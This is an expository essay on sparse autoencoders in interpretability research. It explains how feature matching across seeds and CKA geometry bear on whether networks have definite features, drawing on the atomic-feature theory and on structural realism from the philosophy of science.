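# Sparse autoencoder features that change with seed and method, activation geometry that stays stable, and what this implies for realism about features

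## Sparse autoencoders, feature matching and activation geometry

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained to split the internal activity of a larger network, usually a language model, into simpler parts called features. One feature might respond to percent signs, another to adverbs such as "often" and "frequently". SAEs are used in mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to work out what a trained network computes and how. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, describe the hope behind much of this work, which is that SAEs would list every feature in a model and people could then check the model for safety properties, such as never lying.

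That hope assumes that a network has one correct list of features. Researchers disagree about this, largely on the basis of two kinds of measurement. One compares the features that different SAEs find, and the other compares the overall arrangement of a network's activity.

### Activations and superposition

Each layer of a neural network turns its input into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers called an activation, and passes it to the next layer. In GPT-2 small, an old language model still used as a test bed, the activation for each token (a word or piece of a word) has 768 numbers, so one can picture it as an arrow in 768-dimensional space. Interpretability researchers often assume that concepts correspond to directions in this space, so that an activation is roughly a sum of concept directions, each multiplied by how strongly its concept is present. This assumption is called the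 linear representation hypothesis, and SAEs depend on it.

A space of 768 dimensions has room for only 768 directions at right angles to one another, and a language model presumably deals with many more concepts than that. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) showed that small artificial networks can represent more concepts than they have dimensions by using overlapping directions, which is called superposition. It was unclear at the time how far this result carried over to real networks.

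*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) illustrates the idea with three colors stored in two dimensions, and *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the arithmetic of such a case. Three arrows of length 1, placed 120 degrees apart in a plane, represent red, green and blue. The dot product of any two is −1/2. If only red is present, at strength 1, the activation is the red arrow. Reading it along the three directions gives 1 for red and −1/2 for each of the others. A ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, removes the two false readings, so the recovery is exact. If red and green are both present at strength 1, the readings are 1/2, 1/2 and −1, so the ReLU recovers the right colors at half their true strength. If all three are present equally, the arrows cancel and the activation is the same as for no color at all. The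 scheme works as long as few concepts are present at once, a condition called sparsity.

Superposition would explain why single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, a behavior known as polysemanticity. But Shi and colleagues point out that polysemanticity can also occur without superposition. If the directions for two concepts are at right angles to each other but rotated 45 degrees from the neurons' axes, each neuron responds to both concepts. Either way, the individual neuron is a poor unit of analysis, so researchers look for directions instead.

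### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE takes an activation $x$ with $d$ numbers and tries to rebuild it from a few directions out of a set of $n$, where $n$ is usually much larger than $d$. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, write the standard version as

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b_{\mathrm{pre}}) + b_{\mathrm{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z + b_{\mathrm{pre}}.$$

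The first equation, the encoder, subtracts a learned offset $b_{\mathrm{pre}}$, computes a score for each of the $n$ features, shifts each score by a learned amount $b_{\mathrm{enc}}$, and sets negative results to zero. The result $z$ is the sparse code, a list of $n$ feature strengths that are mostly zero. The second equation, the decoder, adds up the columns of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$, each weighted by its strength in $z$. Each column is a direction in activation space, and together the columns form the dictionary. Below, "feature" means one of the $n$ units of a trained SAE, with its direction and the inputs on which it is active. Many papers call this unit a "latent" to avoid assuming that it corresponds to anything in the network under study.

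Training adjusts the weights to minimize a loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z\rVert_1.$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, the sum of all feature strengths times a constant $\lambda$ that the researcher picks. The penalty produces sparsity by pushing weak features to zero, but it also lowers the strengths of features that should be active. Suppose an activation is exactly 3 units of one dictionary direction. Without the penalty, the best strength $z$ is 3. With it, training minimizes $(3-z)^2 + \lambda z$, which is smallest at $z = 3 - \lambda/2$. For $\lambda = 0.4$, the best strength is 2.8, so the reconstruction is slightly too small.

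TopK, the main alternative, drops the penalty. The encoder keeps the $k$ largest scores and sets the rest to zero:

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b_{\mathrm{pre}})\big), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2.$$

Gao and colleagues adopted TopK because it removes the shrinkage and lets the researcher set the number of active features directly, whereas an L1 penalty requires tuning $\lambda$ by trial and error. However, TopK uses $k$ features for every input, whether simple or complicated. Later variants let the number vary between inputs. BatchTopK fixes only the average number of active features over a batch, and JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each feature.

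Two properties of this setup matter for any claim that SAEs discover what is in a network. First, the researcher chooses $n$. Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4, but this doesn't show that GPT-4 has 16 million features. Second, a low loss doesn't show that the dictionary reflects the network's structure. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely wide SAE with one active feature per input could reconstruct every activation perfectly by having a direction for each, and would reveal no structure. Researchers therefore need other checks, such as retraining the SAE to see whether the same features come back.

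### Matching the features of two SAEs

A number called the seed determines the random weights from which training starts. The loss has many local optima (solutions that no small adjustment improves), so two seeds can lead to different dictionaries. Measuring how much they differ requires pairing up their features first, because the same feature can appear at a different position in each dictionary. Paulo and Belrose illustrate this with a shuffled copy of a trained SAE. Reordering the rows of the encoder and the columns of the decoder in the same way makes the weight matrices look very different, but the copy has the same features and computes the same function.

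Researchers usually compare two features by the cosine similarity of their directions, which is the dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for directions that coincide, 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposite directions. Cosines between two dictionaries are meaningful here because both SAEs take the same activations as input, so their directions are in the same space. Separately trained networks do not share axes, so their directions cannot be compared directly in this way.

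Given all the cosines, there are two common ways to form pairs. Nearest-neighbor matching assigns each feature in SAE A to whichever feature in SAE B is most similar, and several features in A may end up with the same partner. One-to-one matching forbids this. It looks for the pairing of the whole dictionaries with the highest total similarity, and the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method from the 1950s, finds it without trying every possibility. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, who want the field to make consistency between runs a standard requirement, turn the result into a single score:

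$$\frac{1}{n}\max_{M}\sum_{(i,j)\in M}\lvert\cos(a_i, b_j)\rvert,$$

where $a_i$ and $b_j$ are directions from the two dictionaries and $M$ ranges over all one-to-one pairings.

An invented example with three features per SAE shows how the methods can differ. Let the cosines be:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| A2 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| A3 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.35 |

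Nearest-neighbor matching pairs A1 and A2 with B1, and A3 with B2, with cosines of 0.95, 0.80 and 0.40. If a match requires at least 0.7, two of A's three features have one. The best one-to-one pairing is A1–B1, A2–B2 and A3–B3, with a total of 1.85 and a mean of about 0.62. Under this pairing only A1 has a match, because B1 is paired with A1 and is no longer available to A2. The result also depends on direction, since nearest-neighbor matching from B to A finds a counterpart above 0.7 only for B1. A case like this could arise if A used two features to cover what B covers with one.

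In practice, the choice of matching method has made little difference. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, used nearest neighbors and got almost the same set of matched features when they switched to the Hungarian algorithm. Paulo and Belrose also found that the share of matched features stayed essentially the same.

The threshold of 0.7 is a convention, still used in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). It corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees. In 768 dimensions, two randomly chosen directions usually have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero, so they are very unlikely to reach 0.7 by chance. Features matched at this threshold can still behave somewhat differently. Paulo and Belrose apply a stricter test. They match the encoder vectors and the decoder vectors separately, and count a feature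 as shared only if both matchings give it the same partner and both cosines reach 0.7. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports a strict count of this sort alongside the looser ones, which is good practice because the two can give different percentages for the same pair of SAEs.

Retraining an SAE many times lets researchers compute each feature's reappearance rate, the fraction of the other runs in which it has a match. Gerasimov and colleagues call a feature stable if its rate is at least 95 percent and unstable if it is at most 5 percent.

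### Activation geometry and CKA

Activation geometry is the pattern of distances and angles among a network's activations for a set of inputs. We can measure it without an SAE or feature matching. We run a network on $n$ inputs ($n$ now counts inputs, not features) and stack the activations as the rows of a matrix $X$. The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ of the Gram matrix $K = XX^{\top}$ is the dot product of the activations for inputs $i$ and $j$, so $K$ records how similar the network's activations are for each pair of inputs. For the same inputs, a second network or another layer of the first gives a matrix $Y$, whose Gram matrix $YY^{\top}$ is also $n \times n$ even if its activations have a different length.

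Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed comparing the two tables with centered kernel alignment (CKA). In the usual linear form, one first subtracts from each column of $X$ and $Y$ its mean and then computes

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment*, give an equivalent description that is easier to remember: CKA is the cosine between the two centered Gram matrices, treated as long vectors. It runs from 0 to 1. The arithmetic is thus the same as in feature matching, but it applies to tables of similarities between inputs and not to directions in a dictionary.

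In their survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) list the changes to activations that leave the CKA score unaltered: reordering the neurons, rotating or reflecting the whole space, multiplying every activation by the same positive number, and adding the same vector to all of them. Stretching some directions more than others generally does change the score. For example, if four inputs have activations (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), rotating the plane by 45 degrees gives every activation new coordinates, but the CKA with the original is exactly 1. Stretching the first axis threefold instead lowers it to about 0.78. *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations* (2026) sets out a related result for uncentered Gram matrices: two sets of activations of equal width have the same matrix exactly when a rotation or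 reflection turns one set into the other.

Kornblith and colleagues gave two reasons to count stretching as a difference, even though the next layer could undo it and leave the network's output unchanged. First, a measure that ignores all invertible linear changes cannot distinguish between any two sets of activations that have full rank and at least as many dimensions as there are inputs. Second, training is sensitive to scale. Networks trained from different starting weights tend to share the directions that carry the most variation, and a measure that ignored scale would miss this.

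CKA describes how activations are arranged, but not what later layers do with them. Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021), in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, joined the first part of one network to the last part of another through a simple trained layer. They found that combinations that performed well could still differ in CKA.

### The contrast and three ways to read it

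SAEs trained on the same activations with different seeds share only some of their features. Paulo and Belrose found that 30 percent were shared in the largest model they tested, while *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) reports matches for 55 to 92 percent, with the lowest share in the largest dictionary. Activation geometry often looks much more stable, even between separately trained networks. In *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026), for example, the mean CKA between seeds is 0.90 for one set of language models, compared with 0.67 for networks with random weights.

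Does this contrast favor realism about structure over realism about individual features? There are three main readings:

- Feature realism holds that a network has a definite set of individual features, which a good enough method would find.
- Structural realism, a position from the philosophy of science, holds that only the structure that features jointly describe is real, or at least that we can know nothing beyond it.
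- A third reading takes features as descriptions, to be judged by their usefulness (the pragmatic version) or real only relative to a method and its assumptions (the perspectival version).

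## The case for real individual features

Feature realism matters most for the hope of using a complete list of a model's features to check its safety. Lewis Smith (2024), in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, traces this hope to *Toy Models of Superposition* and to Chris Olah's *Interpretability Dreams* (2023). A long list of understandable features would not be enough, because the list must be complete before one can conclude that a model has no feature for lying. If several different lists describe the model equally well, the absence of lying from one of them proves little. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, describe the goal as a canonical set of units, meaning a unique and complete list of atomic features, and doubt that SAEs can provide it.

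### The strong feature hypothesis

Smith, who worked on interpretability at Google DeepMind, set out the realist view in order to question it. The weak version of the linear representation hypothesis is that networks represent some or many of the features they use as directions in activation space, and the strong version extends this to all or the vast majority of features. Smith considered the weak version well supported and the strong version speculative, since finding many linear representations doesn't show that networks have no other kind. The strong feature hypothesis also assumes that each direction has a single meaning that people can understand in isolation. If all this were true, a large enough catalog of features would completely describe the network's computation.

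Feature realism needs only the claim that a network does all its work with a definite set of directions, some of which may mean nothing to a human reader. Smith compares such directions to the counter in a program's loop, which has a clear role in the program but corresponds to nothing in its input or output. In a later review of the essay, Smith wrote that "is wrong" would have been better in the title than "could be wrong", but called this weaker claim "more defensible and interesting", while remaining skeptical of it.

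In the discussion under the essay, Smith also said that if a network has ground-truth features, SAEs that are wide enough or well enough tuned should converge on them. Smith saw such convergence as potential support for the existence of these features, but knew of no evidence that it happens, even in toy models.

### A postulate and a uniqueness theorem

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, by Kenny Peng, Jon Kleinberg and Nikhil Garg of Cornell University, is an attempt to show that SAEs do converge in this way. The theory has one postulate. For every input $x$, the activation is

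$$f(x) = A\,z(x) = z_1(x)\,a_1 + z_2(x)\,a_2 + \dots + z_M(x)\,a_M.$$

The $M$ columns of $A$ are unit vectors in the network's activation space, and $M$ can be much larger than the number of dimensions. The nonnegative number $z_i(x)$ is how strongly the $i$-th direction is present. Below, "atom" means one of these posited directions together with its strengths $z_i(x)$, as opposed to a feature that an SAE has learned.

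The postulate includes two conditions. At most $K$ atoms are active on any input, and $A$ is well conditioned, which means that for some fixed $\gamma > 0$,

$$\lVert Av\rVert_2 \ge \gamma \lVert v\rVert_2 \quad \text{for every } v \text{ with at most } 2K \text{ nonzero entries.}$$

The second condition ensures that an activation determines its atoms. If two different lists of strengths, each with at most $K$ nonzero entries, produced the same activation, their difference would have at most $2K$ nonzero entries and $A$ would map it to zero, which the inequality forbids. The three color arrows from the previous section satisfy the condition for $K = 1$, with $\gamma$ about 0.71, but fail it for $K = 2$ because equal amounts of all three cancel. An earlier paper, *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026), proved that in sparse linear codes of this general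 kind, the number of features can be exponential in the number of neurons, even if the next layer has to read each one linearly.

The first theorem concerns rival dictionaries. Suppose a well-conditioned dictionary of $n$ directions also reproduces every activation exactly, using at most $k$ directions per input. Peng and colleagues call it efficient if at least one of these holds:

- it has the same size and uses the same number per input ($n = M$ and $k = K$);
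- it uses fewer per input ($k < K$);
- it is smaller and uses less than twice as many per input ($n < M$ and $k < 2K$).

If the atoms' strengths are "rich", the only efficient dictionary is $A$ itself, up to reordering. So no exact description of the activations uses fewer directions per input than $A$ does, and any smaller dictionary must sometimes use at least twice as many. The theorem does not rule out dictionaries that are at least as large as $A$ and use more than $K$ directions per input. The proof assistant Lean has verified the paper's theorems, so any dispute is about the assumptions. *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* (2025) gives a different theory of atoms, with its own uniqueness proof.

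The case $K = 2$ shows why a theorem like this can hold. Richness implies that inputs involving only cats and trees fill the plane spanned by the cat and tree atoms, so a rival with $k = 2$ must have two directions that span the same plane. The same is true for cats and sidewalks. These two planes intersect in the line along the cat atom. Since the rival is well conditioned, its two pairs of directions can span these planes only if they share a direction, which must be the cat atom.

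Formally, $z$ is rich if, for every choice of $K$ atoms, the strengths that occur when only those atoms are active do not all fit into a finite number of lower-dimensional subspaces. This is a strong condition, because every combination of $K$ atoms has to occur, with strengths that vary separately. In an example from Smith's essay, a model represents colored shapes with six atoms, three for color and three for shape, and two are active at a time. An SAE could instead learn nine features, one for each combination, such as "red circle". If colors and shapes are simply present or absent, these features reconstruct every activation exactly with only one active at a time, which makes them sparser than the atoms. The theorem doesn't apply, because the strengths never vary. If redness and roundness varied independently, a fixed "red circle" direction could no longer reconstruct every red circle's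 activation exactly.

Hierarchies also violate richness, since a text about jazz is always a text about music. Let $a_i$ be the music atom and $a_j$ the jazz atom. Peng and colleagues point out that for any $\lambda \ge 0$,

$$z_i a_i + z_j a_j = (z_i + \lambda z_j)\,a_i + z_j\,(a_j - \lambda a_i).$$

Both sides have a music feature and a jazz feature that are active on the same inputs, but the jazz directions differ. If $a_i$ and $a_j$ are at right angles, the cosine between the two jazz directions is $1/\sqrt{1+\lambda^2}$, which drops below the usual matching threshold of 0.7 once $\lambda$ exceeds about 1.02. Two SAEs could therefore have jazz features that are active on exactly the same texts but don't count as a match. The theory determines when an atom low in a hierarchy is active, but not its direction. If two features always occur together, no reconstruction objective can reliably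 separate them without further assumptions. For this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook treatment, warns against thinking that an SAE reveals "the" unique feature basis.

### The recovery principle

Nobody knows how many atoms a network would have, and the number could easily exceed the width of any SAE that people can afford to train. The second theorem, the recovery principle, covers dictionaries that are too small. Let $p_i$ be the share of inputs on which atom $i$ is active, and let $T(n)$ be the sum of these shares over all atoms except the $n$ most common. Under certain conditions, an SAE of width $n$ has a close counterpart of every atom for which

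$$p_i \ge C\,T(n),$$

where the constant $C$ depends on neither $n$ nor $M$. One condition is that the SAE's loss is within a constant factor of the best possible. Another is that it has the right sparsity, $k = K$. Finally, each atom must sometimes be active without any given other atom, and the strengths must be well spread out.

Peng and colleagues explain the idea with a vocabulary game. A person who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day might save effort by coining the word "sidewalktree". But they would then need a second word to remove the sidewalk when describing a tree on its own. The ordinary words "tree" and "sidewalk" work better overall, so even a small vocabulary tailored to one person's life would contain many ordinary words, starting with those the person needs most.

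As $n$ grows, $T(n)$ shrinks and more atoms are guaranteed, starting with the most common. Realists therefore have reason to expect SAEs to disagree in part. Two dictionaries should share the most common atoms but may differ on the rest, and a dictionary trained on other data should favor the atoms that are common in that data.

The guarantee is weak. If the $i$-th most common atom has a prevalence proportional to $1/i^2$, then $T(n)$ is roughly proportional to $1/n$, and the guarantee extends to about rank $\sqrt{n}$, times some constant. That is on the order of 64 atoms at width 4,096 and 362 at width 131,072. If most of an SAE's features are reproducible, the theorem accounts for only a few of them. But when Peng and colleagues simulated 512-dimensional data from up to 4,096 known atoms, SAEs recovered a far larger share of the atoms than the theorem guarantees. Smith had not seen this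 kind of convergence in a toy model, and it shows that SAEs can find atoms when the data have them.

A third theorem extends the principle to hierarchies, in which a wide enough SAE should have features for both music and jazz.

### Tests on two embedding models

The theorems predict that many features of a small SAE should reappear in all larger ones, that SAEs trained on different data should share features, and that sufficiently wide SAEs should contain both broad and narrow features. Peng and colleagues tested these predictions on Gemini Embedding 2 and Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B, two models that turn a whole text into a single vector for uses such as search. They trained TopK SAEs on about 90 million texts, repeatedly doubling the width from 512 to 131,072 and raising $k$ from 32 to 128 as the width increased.

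They call a feature persistent if it has a one-to-one match, with a cosine of at least 0.7, in every larger SAE. At width 4,096, 72.6 percent of the Gemini features and 69.4 percent of the Nemotron features had matches in all five larger SAEs. Matching features by their strengths across texts instead of their directions gave 59.7 and 66.4 percent. Common features were more likely to persist, as the theory implies. At widths from 16,384 to 65,536, a randomly chosen persistent feature was more common than a randomly chosen non-persistent one 80 to 92 percent of the time.

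For the second prediction, Peng and colleagues trained SAEs of width 16,384 on different mixtures of datasets, such as datasets built from Wikipedia and datasets that were not. Between 26 and 59 percent of features had a match across mixtures. For principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the mutually perpendicular directions along which data vary most, the median was 1 percent and the maximum 15 percent. They infer that similarity between the datasets cannot fully explain the SAEs' agreement. This is reasonable, but PCA is a weak baseline. When several directions have nearly equal variance, a small change in the data can rotate them into one another, so PCA directions would often fail to match even on activations built from atoms. A harder test would be to train SAEs on artificial activations with similar statistics but no atoms, and see how many features match.

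To test the third prediction, they looked for the single feature that best identified each category in labeled hierarchies of word prefixes, places and organisms. Average accuracy was highest at the two largest widths at every level of the hierarchies. Some broad features disappeared at middle widths and returned at larger ones. The next table tracks the feature that best identifies words beginning with "a" in the Gemini SAEs. Each entry is the percentage of words with a given longer prefix on which that feature is active.

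| Width | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100 | 96 | 88 | 99 |
| 2,048 | 100 | 24 | 34 | 39 |
| 131,072 | 100 | 95 | 93 | 98 |

At width 2,048, separate features for "ab", "ap" and "as" fired on most of these words in place of the broad feature. This is called feature splitting, and many researchers had assumed that it continues as SAEs grow. At width 131,072, however, the SAE had both the broad feature and the narrow ones.

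However, $k$ also rose from 32 to 128 between these rows. When Peng and colleagues retrained the smaller SAEs with $k = 128$, the dip in the middle vanished. They conclude that splitting may come mainly from allowing too few active features. If so, the broad features returned more because $k$ was better chosen than because the SAEs were wider. The same control lowered persistence at width 4,096 to 58.7 percent for Gemini and 63.6 percent for Nemotron. That is still a majority, but the earlier figure of about 70 percent depends partly on $k$, and nobody knows the right value for it.

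### Mixed features and the choice of seed

Peng and colleagues propose that many of the features that don't persist are "molecules", single SAE directions that combine several atoms. Suppose texts about cats activate a pet atom and a cat atom, and texts about dogs activate the pet atom and a dog atom. If an SAE has only one feature available for these texts, it will learn a blend dominated by the pet atom, which is active on all of them. With two features, it will learn "pet plus cat" and "pet plus dog", and no feature will be active for pets in general. With three, it can learn the atoms separately.

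If all the strengths equal 1, however, the two-feature solution reconstructs everything perfectly with only one active feature per text, while the atoms need two. The atoms then offer neither better reconstruction nor greater sparsity. As with the colored shapes, only texts in which "pet" and "cat" vary separately could favor them.

The account makes sense of some puzzling features. One in the width-4,096 Gemini SAE responds to mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and questions about the Transformers films. Peng and colleagues rebuilt its direction from 17 features of the width-131,072 SAE, and the result had a cosine similarity of 0.975 with the original. The largest contribution came from a feature for the word "transform", and smaller ones came from separate features for the films, for electrical transformers and for change in general. Molecules that share an atom should also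 point in similar directions, and this similarity should fade as larger dictionaries break them up. Among the features for prefixes beginning with "a", the median cosine fell from 0.14 at width 32,768 to 0.01 at width 131,072. These analyses use the largest SAE's features as stand-ins for atoms. They show that a small dictionary's features can break down into those of a larger one, but a still larger dictionary might break those down further.

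Peng and colleagues also retrained three of the Gemini SAEs with a different seed:

| Width | $k$ | Matched in the other seed's SAE | Persistent in all larger SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 470 (91.8%) | 303 (59.2%) |
| 4,096 | 32 | 3,564 (87.0%) | 2,974 (72.6%) |
| 32,768 | 64 | 17,856 (54.5%) | 15,881 (48.5%) |

The share of features that match across seeds falls steeply with width. A defender of the theory can reply that the counts rise in both columns, as expected if each larger SAE adds rarer atoms to a growing shared set. But almost 15,000 features of the widest SAE in the table had no match in the other run, and the theory doesn't specify how many unmatched features there should be. Some could be molecules, and others could be rare atoms that only one run happened to find.

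Because $M$ is unknown, a falling share at any one width cannot refute the theory. A rise would be informative, because nearly all of an SAE's features should become reproducible as its width approaches the true number of atoms, given the right $k$. Something like this happened in the simulations with hierarchical data, where the persistent share of directions rose from 61.5 percent at width 128 to 91.8 percent at width 2,048, with 3,072 true atoms. In the Gemini SAEs, the share fell between widths 4,096 and 32,768. Either the model has far more atoms than these SAEs have features, or it has no definite set of atoms.

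The table also shows that agreement between seeds is not enough to establish that a feature is a basic unit of the network. At width 512, 91.8 percent of features matched across seeds, but only 59.2 percent persisted in every larger SAE. At least about a third of the dictionary therefore matched across seeds but was missing from some larger SAE. By the theory's standard, these features are probably molecules. Two SAEs trained on the same data with the same limited number of features can learn the same combinations.

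### Does persistence show that atoms exist?

The uniqueness theorem assumes that an atomic dictionary exists, which critics of feature realism deny. Peng and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that one could even take the strength of the theorem's conclusion as evidence against its premise. They base their case for atoms on the three predictions instead, so how strong that case is depends on how surprising the results would be if there were no atoms.

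Some persistence would not be surprising. Text collections contain large groups of similar items, such as recipes and descriptions of schools, and an embedding model puts similar texts close together. Any method for finding sparse structure might assign a direction to each large group at any width, and it would recover the most common groups most reliably. Peng and colleagues partly answer this objection by also sorting the texts with k-means, a standard clustering method. They found that the k-means clusters all became smaller as their number increased, while larger SAEs kept about as many broad features as smaller ones. But k-means clusters have to shrink on average because each text goes in exactly one cluster, whereas an SAE can keep a broad feature alongside narrow ones.

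In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) offer a separate argument for why atoms should exist. They assume that data arise from hidden variables, such as whether a picture contains an elephant. They argue that a network trained on classification will, under suitable conditions, represent these variables linearly, and that sparse coding can then recover them one by one. The atomic theory would then no longer have to assume that networks contain atoms, but it would have to assume that the world itself is divided into a definite set of variables. Klindt and colleagues acknowledge that this is controversial and compare it to positing an ideal Platonic reality, though they think the argument also works if the variables are just properties that can be extracted from the data.

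Peng and colleagues consider a similar extension, in which different models share the same atoms and differ only in the directions they assign to them. An earlier version of their work, *A Theory of Atomic Features and Four Testable Predictions*, listed this as a fourth prediction. They compared the largest Gemini and Nemotron SAEs by how strongly their features activated across texts. At a correlation threshold of 0.7, about 11,000 of 131,072 features matched, leaving more than nine in ten without a counterpart. At 0.5, about 27,000 matched. The matches include specific topics such as trade tariffs and half-angle identities in trigonometry.

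Even a reproducible dictionary might not contain the units that a network computes with. Bushnaq objects in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that these units need not form a dictionary for the network's activations. The three tests don't address this objection, because they compare dictionaries with one another or with human labels and never change a feature to see what the model does differently. Embedding models are also poorly suited to settling the matter, because the vectors in these experiments are the models' final outputs and no later layer uses them. Peng and colleagues suggest testing the theory next on the residual stream, the running activation that a language model's layers read from and add to. Seed studies on language models, such as Paulo and Belrose's, have so far produced less encouraging numbers.

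## The case for real structure without real individual features

Feature realists can explain the differences between SAEs by saying that each run finds only some of the network's features. Another response is structural realism, which means believing only in the structure that stays the same when the features change, not in the individual features. Philosophers of science developed this view for electrons, fields and other things that nobody can observe directly, and it doesn't fit neural networks perfectly.

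### From Fresnel to Maxwell

The no-miracles argument, which Hilary Putnam made famous, is that the success of science would be a miracle if its best theories were not at least approximately true. Larry Laudan objected in 1981 that many successful theories referred to things that don't exist according to current science, such as caloric, the supposed fluid of heat. The same may be true of today's theories. John Worrall brought structural realism into the modern debate in 1989 as a way to accept both arguments, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Realism* (2007).

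Worrall's main example comes from optics. In the early nineteenth century, Augustin Fresnel treated light as a vibration of the ether, an elastic solid that supposedly filled all space, and worked out how much light a surface such as glass reflects. For light that vibrates at right angles to the plane containing the incoming and reflected rays, the result is

$$\frac{\text{reflected amplitude}}{\text{incoming amplitude}} = \frac{\sin(i-r)}{\sin(i+r)},$$

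ignoring the sign. Here $i$ is the angle of the incoming ray and $r$ the angle of the ray inside the glass, both measured from the perpendicular. If light meets ordinary glass at 45 degrees, $r$ is about 28 degrees and the ratio is about 0.30, so the glass reflects about 9 percent of the light's energy.

The same equation follows from James Clerk Maxwell's later theory of the electromagnetic field, which has no elastic solid in it. The amplitude, which Fresnel took to be how far the ether moves, is the strength of the electric field in Maxwell's theory. Worrall wrote that "the continuity is one of form or structure, not of content", and concluded that we should believe in the structure that a successful theory describes but not in its account of what has that structure. This view avoids Laudan's argument because the structure survived, and it explains Fresnel's success without a miracle because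 the structure was right.

The retained structure need not be an equation. Eighteenth-century chemists thought that a burning material releases phlogiston, a substance that does not exist. But they classed burning, breathing and calcination (heating a metal in air until it turns to powder) as one kind of process, and smelting ore as the reverse. Antoine Lavoisier's oxygen theory kept this classification.

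Worrall credited the idea to Henri Poincaré, who held that past theories had captured the true relations between objects that nature will always hide from us. Bertrand Russell reached a more extreme view in 1927, starting from the claim that we have direct access only to our own perceptions. He argued that if different perceptions have different causes, and the relations among perceptions have the same structure as the relations among their causes, then we can know the external world only up to isomorphism. Two collections are isomorphic if we can pair off their members so that a relation holds among members of one exactly when a corresponding relation holds among their partners in the other. On Russell's view, we can learn this pattern of relations from physics, but not which relations they are.

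### Two forms of the view and their counterparts in networks

Worrall and Russell held epistemic structural realism, the view that hidden things have natures of their own but we can learn only their structure from science. James Ladyman, Don Ross and Steven French defend ontic structural realism, according to which structure is all there is. Profumo (2026), in *Cosmology as Representation*, summarizes the ontic view as the claim that relations and patterns exist rather than objects with intrinsic properties.

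Ladyman argues for going further because the epistemic form doesn't solve the problem it was meant to solve. If a theory still refers to hidden objects, only less directly, then a change of theory still changes what those objects are supposed to be. The obvious objection is that relations need something to relate. The philosopher Frank Jackson considered identifying things with their relations, but thought this would make it a mystery what stands in those relations. Ladyman and others add that the structure is modal, meaning it covers what would happen as well as what does. For example, physicists have kept Newton's explanation of why the same side of the Moon always faces the Earth, along with its consequences for other cases, although general relativity has replaced his theory of gravity.

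For neural networks, retraining takes the place of theory change:

| Philosophy of science | Neural networks |
|---|---|
| A new theory replaces an old one | Researchers retrain an SAE, or the network itself |
| Ether, caloric, phlogiston | SAE features that don't come back |
| Fresnel's equation | Recurring distances between activations, subspaces or curved surfaces |

The music and jazz features from the previous section show how structure could be real even if individual features are not. Two SAEs may have different jazz directions, but in both SAEs the music and jazz directions span the same plane.

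On the epistemic reading, one of the jazz directions may be the network's real jazz feature, but we can't tell which from the activations. On the ontic reading, there is no fact about which direction is right, just as there is no fact about which line of longitude is really zero. Either way, a test for whether a model is lying would have to rely on something that recurs across seeds and methods, such as a subspace.

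### Does retraining resemble theory change?

The analogy has an obvious weakness. Maxwell's theory came after Fresnel's and explained more, whereas SAEs trained with different seeds fit the activations about equally well, and none improves on another. This looks more like the underdetermination of theory by evidence, in which the same evidence fits several incompatible theories, than like the history of science. Underdetermination is harder to dismiss for SAEs than for scientific theories. Many scientific realists consider it a merely theoretical worry because scientists usually find some way to choose between rivals, but anyone can produce a rival SAE dictionary by changing the random seed.

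Profumo's essay on cosmology offers a better model for this situation. Profumo argues that structural realists usually look for structure within the best current theory, but should look for what rival descriptions share. For example, physicists can write quantum mechanics in Schrödinger's form, in Heisenberg's, or as a sum over paths. The mathematics differs greatly, but the physical content is the same. On this view, the objective content of cosmology is whatever one can extract from observation and still find under every admissible description.

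Much then depends on which descriptions we admit. Profumo warns that the proposal becomes trivial if we admit every description, and that it reduces to comparing notations if the standard is too narrow. Both problems arise for SAEs. If we admit every dictionary that reconstructs the activations, including the infinitely wide one with a separate direction for each activation, the dictionaries have little in common beyond the activations. But if the atomic theory is true of a network and we admit only the dictionaries that Peng and colleagues call efficient, their uniqueness theorem leaves a single dictionary, and every individual feature in it is invariant. So the differences between SAEs support structural realism only if the SAEs are equally good descriptions, which feature realists can deny.

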